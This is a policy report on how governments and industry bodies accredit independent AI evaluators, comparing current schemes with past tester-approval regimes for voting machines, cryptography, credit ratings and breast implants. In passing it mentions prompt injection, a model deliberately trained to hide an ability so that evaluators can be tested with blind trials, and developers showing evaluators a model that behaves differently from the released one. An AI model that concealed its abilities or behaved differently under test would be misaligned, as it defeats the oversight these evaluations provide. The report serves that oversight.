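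On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about those people. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that his office called the laws the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. That claim is debatable, because Connecticut had already enacted its pilot and Virginia had acted too. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that Virginia's governor approved a bill on a framework for IVOs in April.

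| | Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) | Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Designates IVOs | Registers AI auditors |
| Who has to take part | Nobody | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law |
| What an evaluator submits | Qualifications, benchmarks, metrics, methods and proof of independence | Specified information and an annual fee |
| Deadline for the state | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |

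The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must consider whether an applicant can do that work, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

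The agency will therefore receive a description of Larkfield's methods and must decide whether Larkfield is good at choosing methods, but it does not have to test them. The law would allow it to add a proficiency test to its criteria, since the four considerations are only a minimum.

Designation brings limited benefits. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. This is a sensible way to discourage people from reading a state designation as a finding that a model is safe, though many of them won't see the notice.

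Fathom, the non-profit that also supports federal licensing, sponsored SB 813. A California Senate analysis of the bill's 2025 version said Fathom hoped to become an approved body itself. A later draft, according to a California Assembly analysis, would have created a separate commission on AI standards and safety. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency.

AB 1405 is closer to a licensing scheme, because from 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. According to the summary of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, give the client a signed statement that the audit followed the law, and stay out of audits where they have an interest that could impair their judgment. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor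 from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

The final law is weaker than an earlier draft in at least one respect. The draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, but the law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Larkfield might never need to register. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer had followed its published safety framework would probably qualify, but scoring a model on capture-the-flag tests probably would not, unless a state law came to depend on the score. The registry will therefore mostly affect people who audit procedures. Registration is also poor evidence of skill, because the law requires auditors to provide information and behave properly but does not require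 their results to be correct.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to let one audit satisfy several similar requirements.

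These laws could soon matter much more. In November, a panel of four experts recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One of the four, Rob Reich of Stanford University, is a former senior adviser to the US institute. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027.

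If the legislature agreed, the law would require developers to use evaluators, and the criteria for IVOs would be the obvious way to decide which evaluators qualified. The agency has until 2028 to write those criteria, although Newsom has told it to hurry. If a testing requirement took effect before the criteria were ready, developers would choose their own evaluators.

### Singapore

Singapore plans to accredit testing firms directly, a step that UK officials considered and postponed.

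The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, will run the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported that the launch was planned for the third quarter of 2026. Accredited firms will get a place on an official list, recognition for their ability to test AI for technical risks, and introductions to possible customers. The foundation promised to assess firms against a "meaningful and practical bar", but it is unclear from that phrase whether it will examine a firm's tests or only its people.

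The programme has some practical experience to draw on. Since February 2025 the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox has tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors to work out what to test and how. The risks it covered included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.

These were applications, such as an assistant in a hospital or a bank, not newly trained models. A bank's assistant has a defined job, so a tester can write down what it should and shouldn't do. That probably makes the tester's competence easier to judge than that of Larkfield, which examines everything a model might do for an attacker. So Singapore could be right to start accrediting now, even though it hasn't solved the problem that worries the UK institute.

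### CREST

CREST, an international non-profit that has long accredited cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation in August 2026 for firms that test the security of systems built on language models. According to Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, assessors examine a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its individual testers, its methods, tools, governance and quality controls, and the evidence for its conclusions.

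The last item is unusual among these schemes. An assessor who asks for the evidence behind a past conclusion can follow one piece of work from start to finish, and may notice that a confident verdict rests on three attempts. A firm must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission) or apply for both accreditations together, so the AI accreditation builds on a skill CREST already knows how to assess.

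It covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, memory, plug-ins and the other software it can control. A typical job might be to test whether a stranger can trick a company's chatbot into revealing customer records. Larkfield instead tests whether a model can attack something else. CREST's mark would be decent evidence that Larkfield understands hacking, but weak evidence that it interprets a result of 12 flags correctly.

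No law requires the accreditation, so its value depends on whether buyers ask for it. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said members had asked for the scheme because their clients wanted to know more about their credentials. At the launch, the technical director of Sentrium Security, a member firm, said the firm intended to apply.

### The European Union

The EU's rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models, so they are more relevant to METR or Larkfield than the schemes in Singapore or at CREST. The rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

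A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to have independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets.

Nobody approves an evaluator in advance. The developer decides who meets the conditions and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If Larkfield wanted to test a model under the code, it would have to persuade the developer, and the AI Office might question the decision later. The conditions cover the evaluator's staff and security. The code also sets standards for the tests, including realistic elicitation, but a firm does not have to prove in advance that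 it can meet them.

A developer is exempt from external evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption lets developers proceed when evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a developer with very high standards for evaluators could end up with none.

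The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Because the Commission chooses these experts, it could give candidates a practical test.

### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

Some evaluators have set a standard of their own without waiting for governments. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a standard called AEF-1. At a minimum, it requires that outside evaluators have enough access to the model, are independent of the developer, and are open about how they did the work. A good test is hard to run without these conditions, though meeting them does not guarantee one. A shared standard also makes it easier for a small firm to refuse a client who wants to edit its conclusions.

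The forum also hosts a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators in September 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that the signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. In the same month, another new group on AI evaluation officially launched in New York before UN officials. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, gave the closing remarks and urged countries and AI companies to set up standards committees.

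No public authority enforces the forum's standard. An evaluator that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps its standing among its peers, but not its right to work. That could change under California's SB 813, which would require the agency to consider existing standards, including those published by AI auditors, when it writes its criteria, and to have procedures for suspending IVOs that fail to follow appropriate standards. If the agency adopted parts of AEF-1, an IVO that ignored them could lose its designation.

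### Who looks at the method?

| Scheme | Who approves | Does the approver see the test method? | What approval brings | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | Consumer protection department | Yes, with metrics and targets | Verification can be evidence in some private lawsuits | Opens October 2027 |
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Yes, in the application | State designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
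| California, AB 1405 | The same agency | Not as a condition of competence | Permission to sell compliance audits | Registry due by January 2029 |
| Singapore | AI Verify Foundation | Not stated in the announcement | A place on a list, and introductions to customers | Launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| CREST | CREST | Yes, with evidence from the firm's work | A mark that buyers can ask for | Launched August 2026 |
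| EU code | The developer, subject to review | Not as a condition of qualifying | The chance to do the external tests the code requires | In use |

Reviewers can't confirm that a method works just by reading about it. An expert who read Larkfield's application could spot an absurdly low limit on computing power, or a plan to give the model only one attempt at each challenge. But they would probably miss a scoring program that records a success whenever the target server crashes, because the application would describe only what the program was supposed to do.

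The joint exercise of November 2024 shows that a review on paper can miss problems that affect an evaluator's scores. Singapore's institute was competent and its method was sensible, so it would surely have passed such a review. Yet its first score on school maths problems was 6.5 points below the US institute's, partly because of how its software extracted answers. The institutes discovered the gap only because they had tested the same model and could compare results.

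Of the schemes that look at methods, CREST's seems the most likely to catch a fault like that, since it examines evidence from real work. Connecticut's has the best requirement, which is that applicants state in numbers what result would be acceptable and where those numbers come from. Neither scheme both examines real work and requires these numbers.

### What a state institute could add

Blind trials are the most obvious thing that a national institute could supply to the other approvers. The UK institute has already helped to train a model to hide an ability, which a consumer protection department couldn't easily do. An evaluator that wanted approval from five approvers would spend about 14,000 hours if each ran its own precise trial, but almost 2,800 if all five accepted the result of one.

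An institute could also use classified knowledge without revealing it. Suppose it has a secret set of hacking tasks based on intelligence about attackers. It picks five models that anyone can download, and Larkfield sends in its scores for them. The institute then checks privately whether the models rank in the same order on Larkfield's challenges as on the secret tasks. It needs to tell the approver only whether the rankings match, and nobody at Larkfield needs a security clearance.

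Five models can be put in 120 orders, so a test that ranked them at random would get the right order less than 1% of the time. A match would be weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, and a set of chemistry questions might produce the same order. The institute would have to include some models that are better at hacking than their general ability would suggest, and some that are worse. It would also have to limit how many times a firm could try, since a firm with enough attempts could find the right order by elimination.

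The institutes also have access to models before release and hold results from many earlier evaluations, which most approvers lack. Developers would probably have to agree before the institutes used either to validate evaluators.

### What a single approver could get wrong

If one national institute approved all evaluators, developers would deal with one set of rules, which would meet the Business Software Alliance's objection, and evaluators couldn't shop around for the easiest approver. With several schemes, shopping around is a danger, and agreements to recognise each other's approvals could make it worse. Connecticut's evaluation has to consider legislation for such agreements with other states. If every state accepted every other state's IVOs, a weak evaluator would need to convince only the most lenient state.

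But a single approver would also spread its mistakes to every evaluator, and they would be harder to find. If one approver had made all evaluators use the UK institute's basic instructions for the 2024 reading test, they would all have reported roughly the same low score, and everyone would have taken that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

A firm with an unusual method would have no other accreditor to apply to. For example, a firm that thought capture-the-flag challenges were a poor guide to real attacks, and had built a better test, would have to convince the people who had approved those challenges. Developers would also know which style of test their models had to face, and could tune the models to it, deliberately or not.

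If a single body approved all evaluators, a new minister could also weaken every approval in the country at once by closing that body, changing its priorities or leaving its posts empty. The US institute, for example, has had three names in three years.

A better arrangement might be for several bodies to approve evaluators and for a national institute to run the blind trials they all use. Connecticut could then demand a high detection rate for hacking while Singapore accepted a lower one for customer-service chatbots, and both would know what they were accepting. Some of the danger would remain, because the institute would in effect decide who passed by choosing which faults to plant. It could reduce that power by letting outside researchers contribute some of the models and by publishing the faults after each round, so that other scientists could debate whether they were the right ones.

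## What happened when governments approved private testers in other fields?

NIST, which houses the US institute, already helps approve private testers of voting machines and cryptography. Both schemes have had problems, but officials checked the testers' work closely enough to find many of them. For credit ratings and breast implants, the approving authorities checked much less closely, and the results were far worse.

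### Voting machines

Most US states now buy only voting machines that the federal government has certified, and private laboratories do the testing. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 split the approval of those laboratories between two agencies. NIST assesses a laboratory's technical competence and recommends it. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which normally has two commissioners from each party, then votes on whether to accredit it. GAO's *Elections* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 12 steps from a laboratory's application to its certificate, including a visit by NIST's assessors, who ask the staff to demonstrate their tests.

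A voting machine manufacturer hires the laboratory that tests its machine, but it may hire only one. Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007) reports that the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) stopped certification work on a Sequoia machine because the company had contracted with two laboratories. Without such a rule, a manufacturer could pay for several reports and submit the most favorable one.

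NIST's early assessments were patchy. The EAC had accredited four laboratories by May 2008, and GAO found that NIST had assessed two of them with checklists that weren't linked to the latest standards. NIST had no written qualifications for its technical assessors, and it kept too few records for GAO to tell how it had reached its decisions. The EAC documented its own reviews just as poorly. Officials at both agencies said they had treated the laboratories consistently, but GAO couldn't verify this.

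The most useful case for anyone planning to approve AI evaluators is that of SysTest Labs, a Denver laboratory that NIST had recommended and the EAC had accredited. In August 2008 NIST raised concerns that SysTest lacked properly validated test methods, used unqualified or untrained staff, and had given manufacturers improper assurances about results. In October a team of eight, six working for NIST and two from the EAC, spent three days watching the laboratory work.

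NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008) reports that SysTest's testers seemed to be running the tests for the first time and changed the procedures as they went along. Three test methods failed because of a faulty procedure, a tester's error or unfamiliar equipment. SysTest's staff said their policy was to validate a method while using it on a real voting machine. NIST called this "unacceptable", because a laboratory that works this way can't tell a faulty machine from a faulty test.

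Larkfield could easily make the same mistake. If it tried new hacking challenges for the first time on a client's model, a low flag count might mean either that the model was weak or that the challenges were broken.

NIST suspended SysTest's accreditation a week before the 2008 presidential election, and the EAC followed three days later. The suspension did not affect the machines used in that election, which had been approved under an earlier system. In a letter attached to the EAC's *Suspension of Accreditation* (2008), SysTest objected that the visitors had happened to see first runs. It added that the EAC had already cleared it of giving improper assurances, that NIST's own team disagreed about what the requirements meant, and that other laboratories had trouble with them too. Some of these objections were probably fair, but SysTest still agreed to change its procedures, and the EAC lifted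 the suspension in March 2009.

NIST found serious faults in SysTest, a laboratory that had passed NIST's own assessment, and confirmed them by watching real tests. Rereading SysTest's application would probably not have been enough.

The public also needs to know when a laboratory lacks approval. Ciber, an earlier laboratory, had still not received interim approval when InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab* reported criticism that the EAC had been too deferential to the industry. Ciber later improved enough for the EAC to accredit it as the fifth laboratory in 2008, according to Scoop's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*.

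The market has since shrunk. One of the five, InfoGard, announced in 2008 that it would not renew, partly because it found the field too volatile. The EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratories (VSTL)* (2025) lists two accredited laboratories, and one of them, SLI Compliance, is SysTest under a later name. Suspending either would now leave manufacturers with only one laboratory, which presumably makes it harder for the EAC to order a suspension.

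The standard for voting machines changes slowly. The EAC issued guidelines in 2005 and a second version in 2021, but did not certify a machine to the second version until July 2025 (EAC 2025). The EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* still includes an application under the 2005 guidelines. Laboratories have had two decades to learn what those guidelines require, and no AI evaluator is likely to have that long with a standard.

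The scheme has also kept running without its leaders, at least for a few months. The EAC lost all its remaining commissioners in July (Huseman 2026, *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*). Its staff were still certifying machines in the autumn, including one whose certification had taken nearly two years (Stella 2026, *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*). They could do so because the commissioners had left written procedures for such a gap. But nobody can update the guidelines, and presumably nobody can accredit a laboratory or revoke its accreditation, because the 2002 law requires the commission to vote on either.

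### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. US federal agencies must use modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard, so a maker without a certificate loses a very large customer. NIST runs the validation programme with a Canadian partner.

The maker hires an accredited private laboratory, as in voting, but here government staff then review the laboratory's report on every module. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the laboratory first submits its documents with a signed recommendation. Officials do a preliminary review and may send the documents back. Reviewers then examine the submission and return a single set of comments. The laboratory responds, sometimes after more testing, and the module gets its certificate once the laboratory and the reviewers have finished a final review.

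On 24 November 2026 there were 182 modules in this process. NIST's *Modules In Process List* gives the position of 174 of them, which add up as follows:

| Stage | Modules | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | 72 | Government |
| Laboratory answering reviewers' comments | 50 | Laboratory |
| Government checking the answers | 20 | Government |
| Laboratory correcting documents after the first look | 15 | Laboratory |
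| Waiting for a review to start | 12 | Government |
| Final checks or payment of fees | 5 | Both |

Officials had therefore already sent comments back to the laboratory for at least 85 of the 174 modules. NIST gives no reasons, so many of the comments may concern paperwork. But even accredited laboratories, working to a detailed standard they know well, routinely submit reports that a second reader wants changed or explained. No one routinely checks AI evaluators' reports in this way.

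Reading everything has caused delays. NIST admitted to a "significant backlog" in June 2022. During the backlog, ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* put the wait for a review to begin at close to two years. It estimated the whole process could take 18 to 30 months and easily cost a maker more than $200,000.

Officials shortened the queue partly by checking less. In 2024 they issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review that were valid for two years instead of the usual five, according to the testing laboratory atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024). In a talk the following October, Lawlor (2025) estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme, which then had 236 modules in process. Officials were planning narrower reviews for some kinds of module and hoped to have no queue by the middle of 2026.

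Government reviewers have nearly cleared the backlog. Of the 12 modules waiting in November 2026, eight had waited less than a month. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had waited since 2025. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that one software firm's module reached the government on 19 May 2026. Six months later, reviewers were already considering the laboratory's answers to their comments.

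A few weeks in the queue might be tolerable for a report on an AI model, but a two-year wait would make the report useless. If the time horizon of leading models kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase about a hundredfold in that time.

Cryptography is also easier to check than an AI model. NIST can give an encryption algorithm inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, which is a proficiency test for the product itself. But validation only shows that a module meets the standard, and the standard can be flawed. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator promoted by the National Security Agency, so a laboratory could correctly pass a module that contained it. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had built a back door into the generator, and NIST withdrew it the next year.

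### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began to recognise certain rating agencies officially. It let brokers set aside less capital against bonds that a recognised agency had rated highly. Other regulators followed, using ratings to determine what banks, insurers and money-market funds could hold. Investors might therefore need a rating to comply with the law even if they didn't trust it.

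The SEC checked very little before recognising a rating agency. For three decades it had no formal published criteria, and its staff mainly asked whether the market already regarded the agency as credible. That test favoured the incumbents, and by 2002 only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had SEC recognition. A 2006 law set up a formal application process but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Under a similar rule, an AI institute could license Larkfield but could not object to its challenges.

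The company selling a bond paid for its rating. A bank that had packaged thousands of mortgages into securities could approach several rating agencies and hire the one whose model produced the most favorable rating.

Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In 2006 it gave that rating to about 30 securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year. The commission called the three major credit rating agencies, including Moody's, "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

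The threat of being sued had not made credit rating agencies more careful. American courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech, and an SEC rule exempted the agencies from the liability that other experts accept when a company quotes them in its sales documents. Congress abolished that exemption in 2010. The agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings, and the SEC's staff allowed issuers of asset-backed bonds to omit the ratings so that the market could keep operating. The agencies' refusal supports the worry that heavy liability would keep AI evaluators out of the market. Standard & Poor's did not settle claims by the federal government and several states until 2015, when it paid $1.375 billion, and Moody's did not settle until 2017, when it paid about $864 million.

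The 2010 law also required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, and created an SEC office to examine every recognised rating agency each year. The SEC is still not allowed to dictate the agencies' methods.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. At least 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as those of other brands.

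A private German firm, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's procedures. PIP chose it in 1997 under European law, which let a manufacturer choose a "notified body", a firm that a national government had designated to check medical devices. With the notified body's approval, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU.

TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design documents and quality control system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each one. During that time TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested and never inspected PIP's business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying. The fraud ended in March 2010, when French government inspectors went to the factory.

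The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices itself, had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in America. The inspectors found serious manufacturing failures, and the FDA sent PIP a formal warning. They did not catch the silicone fraud because they were there for a different product, but they seem to have formed a much worse opinion of the factory than TÜV Rheinland did.

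The courts took more than a decade to decide what the notified body had owed patients. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all the necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. But a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

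An AI developer could do something similar to what PIP did, even without intending fraud, by giving Larkfield one version of a model and releasing another that behaved differently. To guard against this, the UK or US institute could buy the same access to the released model that customers get, rerun a few of Larkfield's challenges and compare the results, without telling anyone in advance.

European law now requires surprise visits at least once every five years, with tests of sample products. Officials from several countries also jointly assess the notified bodies. Under the stricter rules, too few firms qualified in time to recheck all the devices on the market, so in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

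### Why two schemes held up and two did not

| Feature | Voting machines | Cryptography | Credit ratings before 2008 | PIP implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable standard | Yes | Yes | No, each agency used its own methods | Yes |
| The state rechecks the tester's work | Yes, by watching tests and reviewing reports | Yes, every report | No | Hardly, until 2010 |
| Liability to people harmed | Played no visible part | Played no visible part | Weak, and enforced late | Unclear until years afterwards |
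| Who chooses the tester | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Seller of the bond | Manufacturer |
| Legal privilege | Access to most states' elections | Sales to federal agencies | Favourable treatment under financial rules | Sale throughout the EU |

The last two rows are nearly the same in all four columns, so they can't explain the difference. In every case, the company under test chose the tester, and approval was worth a lot of money. These features probably create the danger, because they give a company a strong reason to want a pass and some power over the people who decide. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports the view that it matters who chooses and pays the auditors.

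The two columns on the left differ from the others in the second row. In voting and cryptography, officials examined the testers' actual work, found faults and sent it back, which seems to have limited the danger. A stable standard helped by giving them something to compare the work with, but a standard wasn't enough by itself, as PIP shows.

Liability did little to prevent either failure. It might deter a firm that expected to pay damages, but in 2005 nobody could have said what duties TÜV Rheinland owed to patients. Lawmakers who want liability to work would have to specify those duties first.

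Four cases can't show whether government approval of private testers works in general. Two of them are famous because they failed. NIST's two schemes look good mainly because officials caught some bad work, but no one has measured how many flawed voting machines or encryption modules passed.

### Are these cases typical?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine regimes, eight American and one European. They split an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They examined how much public bodies took part in each step, and scored every industry on seven factors, including how uncertain its risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how secret the information is.

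| Regime | Average score (1 low, 3 high) | Public staff on audit work |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 36 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,822 |
| Medical devices (US) | 2.29 | 1,207 |
| Securities, including credit ratings | 1.5 | 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 8 |

The other four are company accounts, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of power grids and of defence contractors. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were higher and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only those firms.

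By this measure, the four cases are typical of one end of the range, where a private tester does most of the assessment. Cryptography is some way from that end because officials judge the evidence again. European breast implants look out of place because American officials examined medical devices directly, while Europe left a similar product largely to a firm that the manufacturer had chosen.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes how governments arrange audits and does not measure whether the arrangements work. This limit matters in finance, where they score the potential harm to outsiders from credit ratings as low because they used the British government's register of national risks as a guide and picked a technical failure at a big bank as the nearest entry. Given the 2008 financial crisis, that score is far too low. A government that followed the scores would have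 left the credit rating agencies much as they were.

For advanced AI, the average ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on assumptions about the technology. The low end is close to the average for credit ratings, and the high end is above that for nuclear plants. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks or need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle governance and security reviews, and simpler tests such as benchmarks, under public oversight. They roughly estimate that a country like the US might need hundreds of public staff for this.

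### Which of these features AI evaluation has

AI evaluation has no stable standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, and may not get one soon, because the tests become outdated so quickly. The NIST schemes suggest that a standard could instead set requirements that change slowly, such as the rule that a laboratory must validate a test before using it on a client's product. That rule, which SysTest broke in 2008, would apply unchanged to Larkfield.

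Routine state checks are missing too. The federal licensing proposals would allow repeat audits, but no such law is in force.

Developers largely choose their evaluators. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*) propose accrediting evaluators, but warn that those who depend on repeat business from developers have a reason to please them. If the government chose them, evaluators would face a different kind of pressure. Executives at Mojave Research, which examined voting machines for the federal government, told DiMolfetta (*The government was ready to expand its voting security work*, 2026) that pressure over their findings had helped end that work.

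AI evaluators' liability is as unclear as TÜV Rheinland's was. No court appears to have decided what an evaluator owes to people harmed by a model it evaluated, and the June federal draft would have protected licensed evaluators from most claims by those people.

Legal privileges, however, are coming. From October 2027, a developer in Connecticut will be able to use a verification as evidence in some lawsuits. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring large frontier developers to have qualified outside professionals audit their catastrophic risk assessments every year. These companies will then have to buy audits even if no one has found a good way to check the auditors.

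So AI evaluation is closer to credit ratings before 2008 than to either of NIST's schemes. AI evaluators' privileges are still much weaker than the rating agencies' were, and there is time to add the missing checks before those privileges grow. The first check need not take much work. NIST's visit to SysTest took eight people three days, or about 190 hours of work, compared with almost 2,800 hours for a precise blind trial. If Larkfield and its client agreed, an institute could observe Larkfield's challenges in the same way without a new law.

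## Can an approved evaluator be independent of the companies it tests?

Makers of voting machines, encryption products and breast implants chose their own testers, and AI developers mostly do the same. An accreditor can establish that Larkfield, the invented firm that runs hacking tests, is competent, but a competent firm may still soften a report to keep a client.

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators use their own judgment about methods and results, and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working from year to year. By this definition, an evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them.

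### How evaluators depend on developers

The most obvious dependence is financial. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, Garcia and Siegel Singh write that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by assessors the developers selected. This fairly describes the private market, although government institutes test models too. Anthropic's certification by Schellman is an ordinary example, since a company that wants a certificate normally chooses and pays the certifier. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only part of the pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still think that future work depends on a favourable finding.

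METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), so it should avoid this problem. But it still needs access to the developers' models. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who rely on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. Some developers also give researchers free use of their models and can withdraw it at any time. The EU's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), but the developer still decides which evaluators get it.

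Developers also influence the length and scope of an evaluation. METR had only ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch. Evaluators faced very low limits on how many questions they could send, and developers sometimes changed the model during a test, which made the earlier results useless. A developer could therefore get a flattering score from Larkfield without asking for anything improper. If it allowed only one week and few questions, Larkfield would have to stop while the model's score was still rising.

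The developer may then control what the public reads about the assessment. The published version of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic omitted most of the most informative evidence, although METR was free to say so. Other evaluators may have less freedom. Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors, and that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether those assessors were allowed to discuss the work. Unnamed assessors also have little public reputation at stake in these assessments.

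Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is described by Fortune as OpenAI's former policy chief and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Such moves give evaluators knowledge they can hardly get elsewhere, but an evaluator may then be judging former colleagues, or a company in which its staff still own shares.

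### Scale AI and Meta

The US institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator in February 2025. Four months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought about 49% of Scale for roughly $14 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

The institute had published no conditions for Scale's role, so the sale couldn't break any. The partnership continued, and Scale published the DualChem benchmark 16 months after the sale.

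Meta's purchase gave Scale a reason to be lenient with Meta's models and hard on its competitors' models. It also gave those competitors reason to fear that anything they showed Scale would reach Meta. None of this is evidence that Scale did anything wrong. But Scale ran the roughly 30 models in the DualChem comparison and keeps the questions private, so readers have to trust that it treated all the developers alike.

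Existing laboratory standards would not have ensured that an evaluator was independent of the companies it tests. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep checking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, but it doesn't forbid a manufacturer to own the laboratory. Many accredited laboratories belong to the companies whose products they test.

Some evaluators want a stricter rule. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, says that frontier developers should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. Scale would probably have failed the business condition from the start, because it mainly supplied AI training data. After the sale it would arguably have failed the ownership condition too, although the letter doesn't say whether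 a 49% stake counts as ownership.

An accreditor would need to be more exact than that. For a case like Scale's, its rules could have required the following:

- Scale tells the accreditor before a developer buys more than, say, 5% of its shares or gains a seat on its board.
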